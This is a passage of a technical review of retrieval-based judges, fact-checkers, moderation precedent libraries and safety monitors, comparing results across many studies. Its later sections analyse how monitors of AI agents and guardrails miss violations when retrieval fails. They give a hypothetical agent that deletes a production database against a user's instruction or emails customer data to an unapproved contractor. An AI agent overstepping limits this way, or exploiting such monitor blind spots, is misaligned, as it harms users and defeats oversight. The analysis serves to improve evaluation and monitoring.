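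Their tool first uses a language model to choose checks that suit the answers. For factual text, it runs a version of SAFE, which splits each answer into facts, makes them self-contained and searches the web up to three times for each. It leaves out SAFE's relevance step because even off-topic errors matter in this comparison. For code and mathematics, the tool runs programs instead. A language model then reads all the results and chooses an answer. If no check seems useful, the tool uses the ordinary judge.

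Findeis and colleagues compared the tool with two ordinary judges, both using GPT-4o. One had a minimal prompt that asked it to select the better text. The other had the longer prompt from the ArenaHard benchmark, which tells the judge to write its own answer first and then compare the two texts with it. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer, along with some results for code and mathematics.

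| Task | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 88% | 93% |

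On factual answers, search appears to add 18 points over one baseline judge but only 2 over the other. This gap comes mainly from the difference between the baselines, because the tool's scores are nearly the same in both comparisons. Findeis and colleagues reused the same runs of the tool, which fell back on the baseline judge only about 2% of the time on this task. A better prompt alone raised the baseline score by 15 points, at a small fraction of the cost of searching for every fact.

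The remaining 2 points could be due to chance, since a score near 80% on 100 pairs has a standard error of about 4 points. Findeis and colleagues ran everything five times, which averages out randomness in the model's replies but doesn't add new pairs.

GPT-4o probably knew many of the facts already, but with the minimal prompt it didn't check them. Writing its own answer first gave it something to compare the dates and names with. The search tool also makes the judge go through an answer fact by fact, so some of the 18 points may come from that procedure and not from the web pages. Running the same procedure without search would separate the two effects. Findeis and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the procedure, and saw no notable improvement on any of four datasets. With the ArenaHard prompt, the model often failed to give its verdict in the required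 format. These results suggest that the procedure matters a great deal, although GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models are much better at using tools on their own.

The experiment may also understate the value of search, because a judge model can usually answer questions about famous buildings without looking anything up. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much search helps with obscure or recent facts. It does show that developers should try a better prompt before reporting a large gain from retrieval, and Findeis and colleagues likewise recommend testing simpler set-ups.

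Three non-expert annotators also labeled the pairs. They picked the right answer 76.8% of the time when they made a choice, but they called 18% of the pairs a tie, which the judges could not do. If each tie counts as half a point, the annotators' score drops to about 72%. The search tool did better than the annotators by either measure, but so did GPT-4o with the longer prompt and no search.

The programming results are better evidence that outside checks can correct a judge's bias. The judges without tools did worse than chance because they tended to prefer incorrect programs written by GPT-4 to correct ones from the dataset. Running the programs removed that preference. But these results support outside checks in general more than they support retrieval, because running a program produces new evidence about the program being evaluated, while a web search finds something written earlier,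 perhaps about a slightly different question.

Tools did not always help. On a set of 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judge with the ArenaHard prompt and no tools beat every version with tools. On simple programming tasks, where judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues also inspected 30 mistakes on general chat and safety tasks, and in 9 of them the judge had used the wrong tool. Sometimes the judge should have chosen the answer that refused a dangerous request, but it checked the facts and chose the more accurate answer instead.

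Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the tool also has no check on the web pages beyond the judge's own reading of them. If a search for the Ruritanian visa fee returns three travel blogs that all wrongly give $60, the judge has outside evidence for a wrong answer. A judge can consider a page's date or author, but this tool has no separate step that requires it to.

### Judges that retrieve past cases

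An organisation that keeps its own precedent library has more control over the evidence because its staff choose and label the cases. AgentAuditor, Luo and colleagues' system for judging whether an AI agent behaved safely, builds and uses such a library in three stages.

In the first stage, a language model reads each recorded session and notes the setting, the type of risk and how the agent behaved. An embedding model turns the session and each of these notes into vectors. In the second stage, a clustering program groups similar sessions and picks the most typical one from each group, which selects about 10% of the collection. The language model sees the human label for each selected session and writes out reasoning that leads to it. In the third stage, the system finds the eight stored cases closest in content to a new session and gives the judge the three whose notes match best, along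 with the reasoning written for them.

Luo and colleagues tested retrieval with ten language models, and accuracy rose in nearly every comparison they report. On R-Judge, a benchmark of agent sessions with safety labels, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rose from 81.2% to 96.1%, while a single human annotator averaged 95.7%. On a set of security cases, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 49.7% to 81.0%.

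They also changed what the Gemini judge received, which shows where the improvement on R-Judge came from.

| Past cases given to the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| All stored cases, with reasoning | 72.0% |
| Three random cases, with reasoning | 82.8% |
| Three similar cases, without reasoning | 83.3% |
| Three similar cases, with reasoning, matched on content only | 94.1% |
| Three similar cases, with reasoning, matched on content and notes | 96.1% |

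Random cases barely helped the judge, even though they came from the same collection and had the same kind of labels and reasoning. The judge did worse with the whole library than with no cases at all. The benefit came from cases similar to the one being judged. This is strong evidence for retrieval, but it also means a retriever that returns unrelated cases would lose nearly all of the benefit.

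Another test supports the claim that a library can change a judge's standard without training. Luo and colleagues labelled the same 1,476 sessions twice, once with a strict standard for ambiguous cases and once with a lenient one. Without the library, the Gemini judge scored 68.0% against the strict labels and 82.6% against the lenient ones, so its built-in standard was closer to the lenient one. When it was given past cases labelled to the matching standard, it scored 91.3% against the strict labels and 91.4% against the lenient ones.

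The main weakness of these experiments is that the library and the test sessions came from the same datasets. Luo and colleagues kept the library's own cases out of the test, but the remaining sessions involved the same sorts of tasks and risks, so a close match was probably easy to find. The library may have no close match for a new kind of misbehavior. Luo and colleagues also report that retrieval helps less when some of the library's labels are wrong.

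Past cases can work better than written rules when there are many rules. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, tested image guardrails on 11 policies covering subjects from violence to spam, with 16 example images for each policy. They measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.584 with all the policies in its prompt and 0.726 with retrieved precedents instead. The gain was largest for health misinformation and other harms to health, where F1 rose from 0.273 to 0.743, while the score for sexual content fell slightly. Each precedent included a caption and an explanation that the model had written itself. The system kept a precedent only if the model's verdict matched the human label, but no person read the explanations, so the library could contain correct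 verdicts with wrong reasons.

The benefit of precedents also depends on the model that uses them. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. When given the five most similar past decisions, Jev generally got better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, while Laya often just flagged more or fewer posts without distinguishing them any better. Flagging more posts of both kinds catches more violations but also more harmless posts, so a tester who looked only at recall could mistake it for an improvement.

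### Changing a policy by relabelling cases

CaseLaw, the moderation system at Xiaohongshu, labels posts by a vote of similar past cases. To make posts easier to compare, Lu and colleagues' own model, NoteCap, first turns each one into a structured description that keeps the most suspicious phrases word for word and adds the topic, main claim and style. CaseLaw uses this description to search its library of past cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts in the vote only if the new post meets it. Cases where the hostility is only implied have higher thresholds, because a loose resemblance to them is weak evidence about the new post. If 11 of the 16 nearest cases qualify, and 6 of those are labelled "low risk" and 5 "medium risk", CaseLaw labels the post "low risk".

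To test a change of policy, Lu and colleagues used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then introduced exemptions for some posts, such as those that only give legal information or make factual statements about one individual. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, although the text of the posts stayed the same.

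CaseLaw's recall, averaged over the four levels, was 83.9% under the old policy and 82.8% under the new one after the relabelling. A fine-tuned classifier's recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. Class-RAG, the earlier system that gives retrieved examples to a classifier, fell from 78.6% to 66.1%. Class-RAG's library is editable too, but its classifier may have kept applying what it learned in fine-tuning even when the retrieved examples contradicted it. If so, CaseLaw was easy to update because it removed the judge.

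Relabelling takes some work and also relies on retrieval. Staff have to find the cases that a new rule affects, and Lu and colleagues propose using embedding search and keywords to do this. A case that the search misses keeps its old label, which still counts in later votes. A few scattered misses would rarely matter in a vote among 16 cases. But if the search misses a whole group of cases because they use a slang term nobody thought of, new posts with that term will retrieve those same cases, with their old labels. The benchmark already had labels for every post under both policies, so the results don't show how often such a search would fail in practice.

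The retrieved cases can also vary between runs. When Lu and colleagues used general-purpose models instead of NoteCap to write the descriptions, the five nearest cases changed for 8% to 23% of posts, depending on the model and the type of post. With NoteCap, the cases stayed the same across all five runs, which makes a decision easier to reproduce and audit.

A precedent library also needs to be large and varied. CaseLaw's average F1 was 83.8% with 40,000 cases but 64.0% with 1,000. At the full size, it fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, because labels with more cases tend to get more votes. It fell to 69.5% when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates in the library. If moderators mislabel one post and the library holds ten close copies of it with the same wrong label, the copies can outvote every correct precedent.

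Human review of posts without a close match handles content unlike anything in the library, but abuse that imitates harmless posts is harder to catch. If people start using an ordinary phrase as a coded insult, the nearest cases will be old posts that used the phrase innocently. Those posts will be similar enough to count as close matches, so the tool will label the insult "safe" without sending it to a human reviewer.

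## The view that evaluators inherit the failures of their retrieval

When CaseLaw labels a coded insult "safe" because the nearest precedents are innocent, a retrieval failure has caused a wrong verdict. Some researchers think that retrieval limits most tools of this kind and that a better judge would help only a little. Usmanova and colleagues hold this view about fact-checkers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, come close to it for search agents, AI systems that may run dozens of searches to answer one hard question.

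### The argument as a formula

Suppose the packet contains all the evidence a verdict needs with probability r. The judge is right with probability a when the evidence is complete and with probability b when it isn't. The tool's accuracy is then

ra + (1 − r)b

If a judge is correct 90% of the time with complete evidence (a = 0.90) and 50% of the time without it (b = 0.50), a retriever that delivers complete evidence 95% of the time (r = 0.95) gives an overall accuracy of 88% (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50). If r falls to 0.60, accuracy falls to 74%, even though the judge has not changed. Improving the judge would recover only part of the loss. With r at 0.60, raising a from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 5 percentage points, while restoring r to 0.95 adds 14.

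The same formula can be written as b + r(a − b), so the effect of retrieval depends on the gap between a and b. In the example, each 10-point increase in r raises accuracy by 4 points. If b is close to a, retrieval can get much worse while accuracy barely changes. This happens when the judge learned the answer in training, as GPT-4o probably did with the Leaning Tower of Pisa, or when the wording of a claim is enough to predict the verdict.

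A judge with an incomplete packet may also do worse than a judge with no packet at all, because the passages that fill the packet can point the wrong way. If c is the judge's accuracy without any evidence, retrieval is worth having only when

r > (c − b) / (a − b)

In the example, where c is 0.70, the tool would do better without search unless the retriever delivers complete evidence more than half the time.

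The formula assumes that a and b are the same for every claim, but obscure claims are often harder both to find evidence for and to judge. If a tester compares claims that had complete evidence with claims that didn't, some of the difference will come from the claims themselves. A fairer experiment varies the evidence for the same set of claims.

### Default verdicts

When nothing in the packet settles a question, the tool returns a default verdict, which determines what kind of error a failed search causes. Some fact-checkers, such as BAFE, label whatever they can't confirm "not supported", so their failed searches lead to false alarms. A guardrail usually reports "no violation found" unless it finds one, so if it fails to retrieve the rule that an action breaks, it lets the action through without alerting anyone.

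Suppose a tool checks 1,000 answers, 100 of which are incorrect. When the evidence is complete, its judge is right 90% of the time for both correct and incorrect answers. If r, the share of answers with complete evidence, is 0.60, the evidence is incomplete for 400 answers, of which 360 are correct and 40 are incorrect. The tool raises 360 false alarms on these answers if it flags whatever it can't confirm, and misses 40 errors if it passes them.

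Accuracy makes the second tool look much better than it is. The tool gives the right verdict on 360 of the 400 answers, so b is 0.90, the same as a. Its accuracy is therefore 90% whether r is 0.95 or 0.60, but the share of errors it catches falls from 85.5% at the higher r to 54% at the lower. A monitor for rare problems can thus inherit every failure of its retriever without losing any accuracy.

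Developers can specify in the prompt how a judge should treat claims the evidence doesn't mention. *LLMpedia* (2026), which writes out a language model's encyclopedic knowledge and then fact-checks it, allows the verdict "refuted" only when the evidence explicitly contradicts the claim. Its prompt includes three worked examples of this rule, because a judge without the rule tends to treat unmentioned claims as false.

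*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the opposite mistake in question answering on fire-safety regulations, where models with incomplete legal context frequently gave unsupported answers instead of abstaining. Even a judge that always recognised an incomplete packet would send 400 of the 1,000 answers in the example to human reviewers, so poor retrieval would take up staff time instead of reducing accuracy.

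### When the system and its checker share an index

Suppose a travel company's assistant and its fact-checker both search the company's index, which still has the May copy of the Ruritanian fee page. The assistant reads the page and answers $60. The checker retrieves the same page, compares it with the answer, and returns "supported". Both models have read the page correctly, but their agreement is no further evidence that the fee is still $60.

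A high average r can hide this problem. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers and the relevant page is outdated for 50 of them. It repeats the old text in those 50 cases and misreads a current page in another 20, so 70 answers are wrong. A checker with the same index approves the 50. If it catches 90% of the misreadings, it catches 18 of the 70 errors, or 26%. A checker with a separate index that is outdated equally often, but for unrelated pages, would catch about 60 of the 70 (0.95 × 0.90 × 70). Both checkers have an r of 0.95 over the 1,000 answers, but the first one's retrieval failures all occur on answers the assistant gets wrong.

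A separate index helps only if it has different gaps. If both crawlers last visited the ministry's website in June, both copies show the old fee.

*PageRecall* (2026) reports a related result for questions about scientific papers. An auditor model received each question, the system's answer and the cited page, and checked whether the page supported the answer. It could detect support, but support was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. When the system withdrew its unsupported answers, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 90.2% to 53.7%, because many of those answers were correct and the benchmark scored a blank as an error. The pages were not outdated, so the result doesn't measure the visa problem directly, but it shows that checking an answer against the page the system has already cited may reveal little about whether the answer is true.

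### Replacing retrieved evidence with reference evidence

Usmanova and colleagues' study, from August 2026, includes the kind of experiment that the formula calls for, with the claims fixed and the evidence changed. They used four datasets:

- AVeriTeC has 5,783 real-world claims, many of them political, that fact-checking websites had examined, and 32,818 web documents.
- SciFact has 1,409 biomedical claims written by experts and 5,183 research abstracts.
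- ClimateCheck has 3,199 claims from social media and 394,269 research abstracts.
- ClimateFEVER has 7,675 claims about the climate, with evidence from Wikipedia.

The nine models compared were a random guesser, two classifiers that count words, two small fine-tuned language models, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the first- and second-place systems in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, AIC CTU and SANCTUARY.

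No retriever was best in every test. On SciFact, AIC CTU had a recall of 0.73 in its top 5 results, against 0.22 for simple word matching. On AVeriTeC, word matching led with 0.13, and both competition systems scored below 0.08. (Recall on AVeriTeC measures how closely the retrieved text resembles the annotators' answers, so the two datasets' figures aren't directly comparable.) Word matching also overtook AIC CTU on SciFact when the top 20 results were counted, by 0.81 to 0.75. A developer who picks a retriever on one collection can't assume it will also be better on another, or when more results are retrieved.

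To measure how much these failures affect accuracy, Usmanova and colleagues gave the two Llama models the claim alone, then the claim with retrieved passages, then the claim with the reference evidence. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Dataset | Adding retrieved evidence, Llama 8B | Adding retrieved evidence, Llama 70B | Replacing it with reference evidence, Llama 8B | Replacing it with reference evidence, Llama 70B |
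|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | +21.6 | +6.8 | +16 | +14 |
| SciFact | +0.3 | +0.3 | +19 | +18 |
| ClimateCheck | −24.4 | −19.4 | +14 | +15 |
| ClimateFEVER | +3.9 | +20.1 | +20 | +22 |

The gain of 14 to 22 points therefore comes from only two of the nine models, both released in 2024, though it is still large and consistent. SciFact fits the inheritance view best, because the retrieved passages added almost nothing there, while the right ones added 18 or 19 points.

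Dataset errors are unlikely to explain gains of this size. When two Claude models reviewed 40 sampled mistakes, both classed 38% of them as debatable or as errors in the human labels, and Usmanova and colleagues advise against trusting differences below about 5 points. A more serious problem is that reference evidence can be easier to read than anything a retriever returns. AVeriTeC's reference evidence consists of questions and answers that annotators wrote about the claim. Replacing web pages with these supplies the missing facts, but it also means the judge no longer has to find them in a long document.

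ClimateCheck is the dataset on which models judged claims better without retrieved evidence than with it. The smaller Llama model scored 53% from the claim alone and 28% with retrieved abstracts. A fine-tuned model that saw only the claims scored 62%, while the two competition systems, which searched for evidence, scored 37% and 40%. Social media posts share few words with research abstracts, so the retrievers often returned irrelevant abstracts.

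But retrieval can't be the whole explanation. Adding the 14 points gained from reference evidence brings the smaller Llama model to only about 42%, well below its score with no evidence. This sum is rough because the two experiments used slightly different word-matching retrievers. Many of this dataset's labels seem to be predictable from the wording of the claims. A classifier can use that pattern without checking the claims, and the pattern may not exist in the claims a deployed tool receives.

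Usmanova and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck.

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved once | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Retrieved, with an optional second search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Reference evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, bad retrieval cut a strong model's accuracy by more than half. Here a is 0.873, c is 0.810, and b is at most 0.381, because the score with retrieved evidence is an average of a and b. By the formula, the search would have to deliver complete evidence at least 87% of the time to beat the model's memory. Real searches can fall far short. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the packet included all the pages that annotators had cited for only 6 of 39 AVeriTeC claims.

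The threshold would be lower for new claims. Fact-checkers had already published verdicts on the AVeriTeC claims, and the model may have seen some in training. Some of the 43-point loss may also come from abstentions. The prompt let the model answer "not enough evidence" when the passages were insufficient, and that answer earned no credit on a false claim, even if the model could have identified the claim as false without the passages.

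Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck even for a frontier model, since the judge was the same in every condition. This fairly describes the gap between retrieved and reference evidence, but the gap between retrieved evidence and no evidence is harder to attribute to one component. A judge that ignored useless passages and answered from memory would have kept its 81%, so the loss required both a bad search and a judge that followed the results. Following them may even be the right behaviour for a fact-checker, because a verdict from memory has no source that a reader can inspect.

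The optional second search didn't solve the problem either. The judge triggered one on only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims and got 33 claims wrong, so it reached at least 17 of its wrong verdicts using only the first results.

### Evidence that points the wrong way

Incomplete packets can contain irrelevant text or text that supports the wrong verdict, and b is usually lower in the second case. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, built the RAGuard dataset to measure the difference. It has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 documents from Reddit discussions. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 each document with only its claim, and labelled the document misleading if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict. About 11% of the documents got this label, 16% supported the right verdict, and the rest were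 unrelated.

They tested eight models, which had to answer "true" or "false". The table gives the accuracy of five of them.

| Model | No documents | Top 1 result | Top 5 results | Misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
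| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

All eight models did best with no documents, and all eight scored below chance (50%) when given only misleading ones. The prompts included a warning that the context might be irrelevant or false. Including more documents raised the risk of including a misleading one. The top result was misleading for 21% of claims, while the top five included at least one misleading document for 45%.

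These numbers exaggerate the danger for an ordinary fact-checker. Zeng and colleagues selected the misleading documents because they had misled a language model, so low scores on them are partly a result of that selection. Selection can't fully explain the low scores, though, since GPT-4o held up better than the other models even though its predecessor was used to choose the documents. The ordinary search results are a more natural test, and the losses with them were often small, under one point for o4-mini. The collection was also unusually poor, since it consisted only of Reddit posts and had a supporting document for just 36% of the claims.

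Corrective RAG, a method for correcting bad retrieval, made results worse on RAGuard. It scores retrieved documents for relevance and searches the web when its confidence is low. It ran a web search in 70% of cases and often brought back more unhelpful text. Llama 2 scored 37% with the method, compared with 51% without any documents. The method looks for irrelevant documents, so it isn't designed to catch misleading posts about the right subject.

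### How much recall explains among search agents

The experiments described so far replaced or corrupted the evidence. Liu and colleagues instead observed six agents run their own searches. Each agent answered 830 difficult questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with about 100,000 documents, and all six used the same search engine. Human annotators had marked which documents were sufficient to derive each answer, so Liu and colleagues could check whether an agent had found one.

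Accuracy ranged from 38.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 74.1% for GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, and it closely followed the share of these documents that each agent found. Searching more didn't lead to higher accuracy. GLM 5.1 typically ran 14 searches per question, while gpt-oss-120b ran 33. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, because the agents kept searching after they had stopped finding new evidence.

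Six agents are too few for a convincing correlation, so Liu and colleagues also compared agents on the same question. On the 366 questions where some agents found a sufficient document and others didn't, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. The formula's b was therefore close to zero, which makes sense for questions designed to be nearly impossible to answer from memory. Differences in recall accounted for 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b.

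This is good evidence that retrieval matters a great deal for such questions, but every agent used the same search engine, so the differences in recall came from the queries they wrote. An agent that already suspects the right answer may also search for it by name and find the document that confirms it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate this prior knowledge from skill at searching.

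Many errors also came after a successful search. For five of the six agents, 36% to 48% of wrong answers came in runs that had found at least one sufficient document, and for Kimi K2.6 the figure was 52%. When Liu and colleagues gave the relevant documents directly to GPT-4o, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 59.5% for the agents. Better retrieval would not have fixed the remaining 12.5%, at least with GPT-4o reading the documents.

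A smaller test on the open web had similar results. Across four agents and 200 questions, 68% to 88% of the errors occurred without sufficient evidence, although in this test a language model judged whether the evidence was sufficient.

### Whether the results carry over to monitors

The inheritance view is more likely to hold for fact-checking and question answering than for monitoring, because the answer in those tasks usually depends on a fact that the judge may lack. A monitor often has much of the information it needs in the transcript. Whether it inherits retrieval failures should depend on how much its verdict relies on information from elsewhere.

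In Shah and colleagues' test of outdated internet standards, the judges had the texts of both standards, so they could have caught outdated citations without the lookup. The table shows how many of 48 outdated citations each judge caught with the texts alone, then with a complete record of replacements, and then with a record missing half the replacements.

| Judge | No record | Complete record | Half the record missing |
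|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 48 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 48 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 48 | 33 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 47 | 23 |

With the record half empty (r = 0.5), Gemini caught 25, finding everything the record listed and almost nothing else. A simple program that looks up each citation in the same record, without a language model, would catch 24. All four judges would have done better with no record. In 75 of their 77 misses on the missing entries, they made no comment on the answer. Changing the entry from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't bring any judge back to its earlier level.

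However, a complete record also stopped three of the judges from wrongly flagging standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three judges, but it brought these false alarms back too. GPT-5.5 flagged 8 of 48 valid citations without a record, none with the damaged one, and 8 again after the warning. Judges that weighed the record against the texts should have kept the benefit of both, but these seem to have relied on one or the other. The test covers one kind of error in one collection, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

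*External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger test with real traffic, on a safety filter for language models that processes about 12 billion tokens a day. The filter sorts each input into a hierarchy with 16 broad categories, 64 narrower ones and 94 narrower still. Qwen3-8B, a small model, put 46.7% of inputs in exactly the right category with no past cases or rules in its prompt, 57.0% with ten chosen at random, and 82.1% with ten retrieved.

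The effect depended heavily on how fine the distinction was. Retrieval raised accuracy from 79.8% to 89.8% for the broad categories alone, and from 7.5% to 76.4% on the 237 inputs that needed all three levels. The model could usually recognise the general type of harm by itself, so b was fairly close to a, but it had little chance of guessing how this platform distinguishes between similar types of harm. Stronger models also needed the retrieved items. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% without them and 90.4% with them.

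Random items improved the filter, whereas irrelevant evidence often hurt the fact-checkers. Even a randomly chosen case comes from the same platform and shows how its staff apply the categories, so when the search fails, the filter loses most of the gain from retrieval but does no worse than it would without it. Ordinary documents don't have this advantage. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guardrails and found that adding even one harmless, irrelevant document to the context changed some of their verdicts and noticeably lowered their quality.

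For other monitors, the transcript is enough to decide most cases. If a user tells an AI agent not to touch the production database and the agent deletes it, the judge can identify the violation from the transcript alone, provided that a search has retrieved it. But if the agent emails a customer list to a contractor, the verdict may depend on whether the company approved that contractor last week, and a judge using last month's list of approved contractors will get it wrong.

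## The view that most errors arise after retrieval

A judge with an up-to-date list of approved contractors can still reach the wrong verdict. It may confuse two companies with similar names, or find the right name and then enter the wrong answer in its report. Better retrieval can't correct these errors, because the judge already had the right text.

On this view, most errors arise after retrieval, when the judge reads the packet or when other software processes its verdict. Usmanova and colleagues instead call retrieval the main bottleneck. Developers need to know which is true of their tool to decide whether to improve the search or the later steps. A second search, for example, won't help if the judge misread a passage it already had. A tool's overall accuracy doesn't show where its errors arise.

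### Following a claim from the index to the verdict

In November 2026, Martin Pavlíček and colleagues at the University of Ostrava published *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, a study designed to separate the two kinds of error. Their fact-checker runs a hybrid search, reranks the results and puts up to eight passages in the packet. The judge, a small model (Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters), returns a verdict, a written explanation, and an assessment of whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, with a confidence score.

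A program then checks the reply against four validation rules:

- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge assessed the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A verdict of "supported" also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- If the judge assessed some passages as supporting and others as refuting, the verdict has to be "conflicting evidence". That verdict in turn needs passages on both sides.
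- If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

If a reply breaks a rule, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". The rules are meant to stop the tool from making claims it can't support with a passage.

One of the FEVER claims is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the reference evidence, a sentence stating that the holiday honours these contributions. The judge marked the passage as refuting the claim and correctly concluded in its explanation that the claim was false. But it entered "supported" as the verdict. The program found no passage supporting the claim, so it replaced the verdict with "not enough information".

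The final answer was wrong even though the search had worked and the judge had understood the text. This claim would count as a success under a recall score and a failure under an accuracy score, but neither score would show that the error arose between the judge's explanation and its verdict.

### Errors when the evidence is easy to find

Pavlíček and colleagues tested 293 claims, of which 100 came from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. FEVER 2.0 is the successor to FEVER and adds claims written to mislead fact-checkers. They first used small stores that contained only reference evidence. The FEVER store had 46 passages and the FEVER 2.0 store 52, while each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of between one and ten of the annotators' questions and answers. Almost any search of stores this small will succeed, so the remaining errors must come from later steps.

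Of the 293 claims, 228 had reference evidence. The other 65 were Wikipedia claims whose correct label was "not enough information". A single search put the complete evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims, but the tool got 62 of the 228 wrong. The judge had a complete packet in 56 of these cases, the model's reply was unusable in four, and evidence was missing from the packet in only two.

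The most common error was a wrong abstention. The tool returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the reference evidence supported or refuted, and the packet contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15 of those 33, and the validation rules overruled its definite verdict on the other 18.

When the judge abstained, it often seemed to require more explicit proof than the annotators did. For example, one passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, but the judge did not accept this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film, which is arguably reasonable because a film can be both. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site, and the judge replied that the passages didn't address the event itself. In four others, it didn't take a simple further step, such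 as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. Claude, Anthropic's model, proposed these categories and nobody validated them independently, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

Of the 18 overruled verdicts, five followed the Labor Day pattern. Eight came from the rule about reported statements, which often applied to the wrong claims. For example, it applied to a claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states" because the program parsed "states" as a verb of speaking. Across all 293 claims, the rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct.

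The rules did not reduce the total number of correct verdicts on the Wikipedia claims, but they reduced it on AVeriTeC from 71 to 65 out of 100. A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66. Without a record of the verdicts before validation, a developer would probably have concluded that the judge was too cautious and tried to replace it.

Developers still have reason to keep such rules, because a reader can't check a verdict that has no passage to support it, even when the verdict is right. But the rules could use more of the judge's reply. In all five cases like Labor Day, taking the verdict from the judge's assessments of the passages would have given the right answer.

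Pavlíček and colleagues also gave identical packets to ten judges from eight model families, with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Each judge's final verdict was wrongly "not enough information" on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that had a definite answer. Of the 476 such errors across all judges, 391 came from the judges' own abstentions and 85 from the rules. Larger models were not consistently better. The Qwen models with 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters made 17, 37 and 28 of these errors, respectively. Eight of the ten judges sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own assessments of the passages, so the Labor Day error is not limited to one model.

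The comparison has two weaknesses. Nobody checked whether these packets were complete, so some abstentions may have been justified. All the judges are also much weaker than the best current models, which may well make fewer mistakes of this kind.

### Whether more searching helps

Developers often respond to a fact-checker's errors by letting it search again. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with several methods of repeated searching. Suppose the claim is that Ruritania raised its visa fee by a quarter on 1 July, and the retrieved evidence includes the old and new fees but not the date.

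- With an adaptive gate, the model looks at the packet, decides that the date is missing and writes a new query for it.
- With a question ledger, the model starts by listing up to three questions, such as what the old fee was. It searches for each, then runs a follow-up search for any question still open.
- A search agent chooses its own searches, reads passages and decides when to stop, with a limit of six searches and twelve steps.

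None of these improved accuracy in the small stores, where a single search already found nearly everything. They also needed two to seven times as many calls to the language model. A fourth method, which planned a chain of questions and used each answer in the next query, reduced accuracy by 14 to 23 points. The small model often failed to put its plans and answers in the required format, and the researchers counted those runs as errors.

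The full collections allowed a fairer test of extra searching. The tool now had to search 20.8 million passages for the Wikipedia claims and, for AVeriTeC, the archived web pages collected for each claim, 55 million passages in all. The judge and the packet size stayed the same.

| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search, small stores | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 1.0 to 1.1 |
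| Single search, full collections | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Adaptive gate, full collections | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Question ledger, full collections | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Search agent, full collections | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7 to 10.9 |

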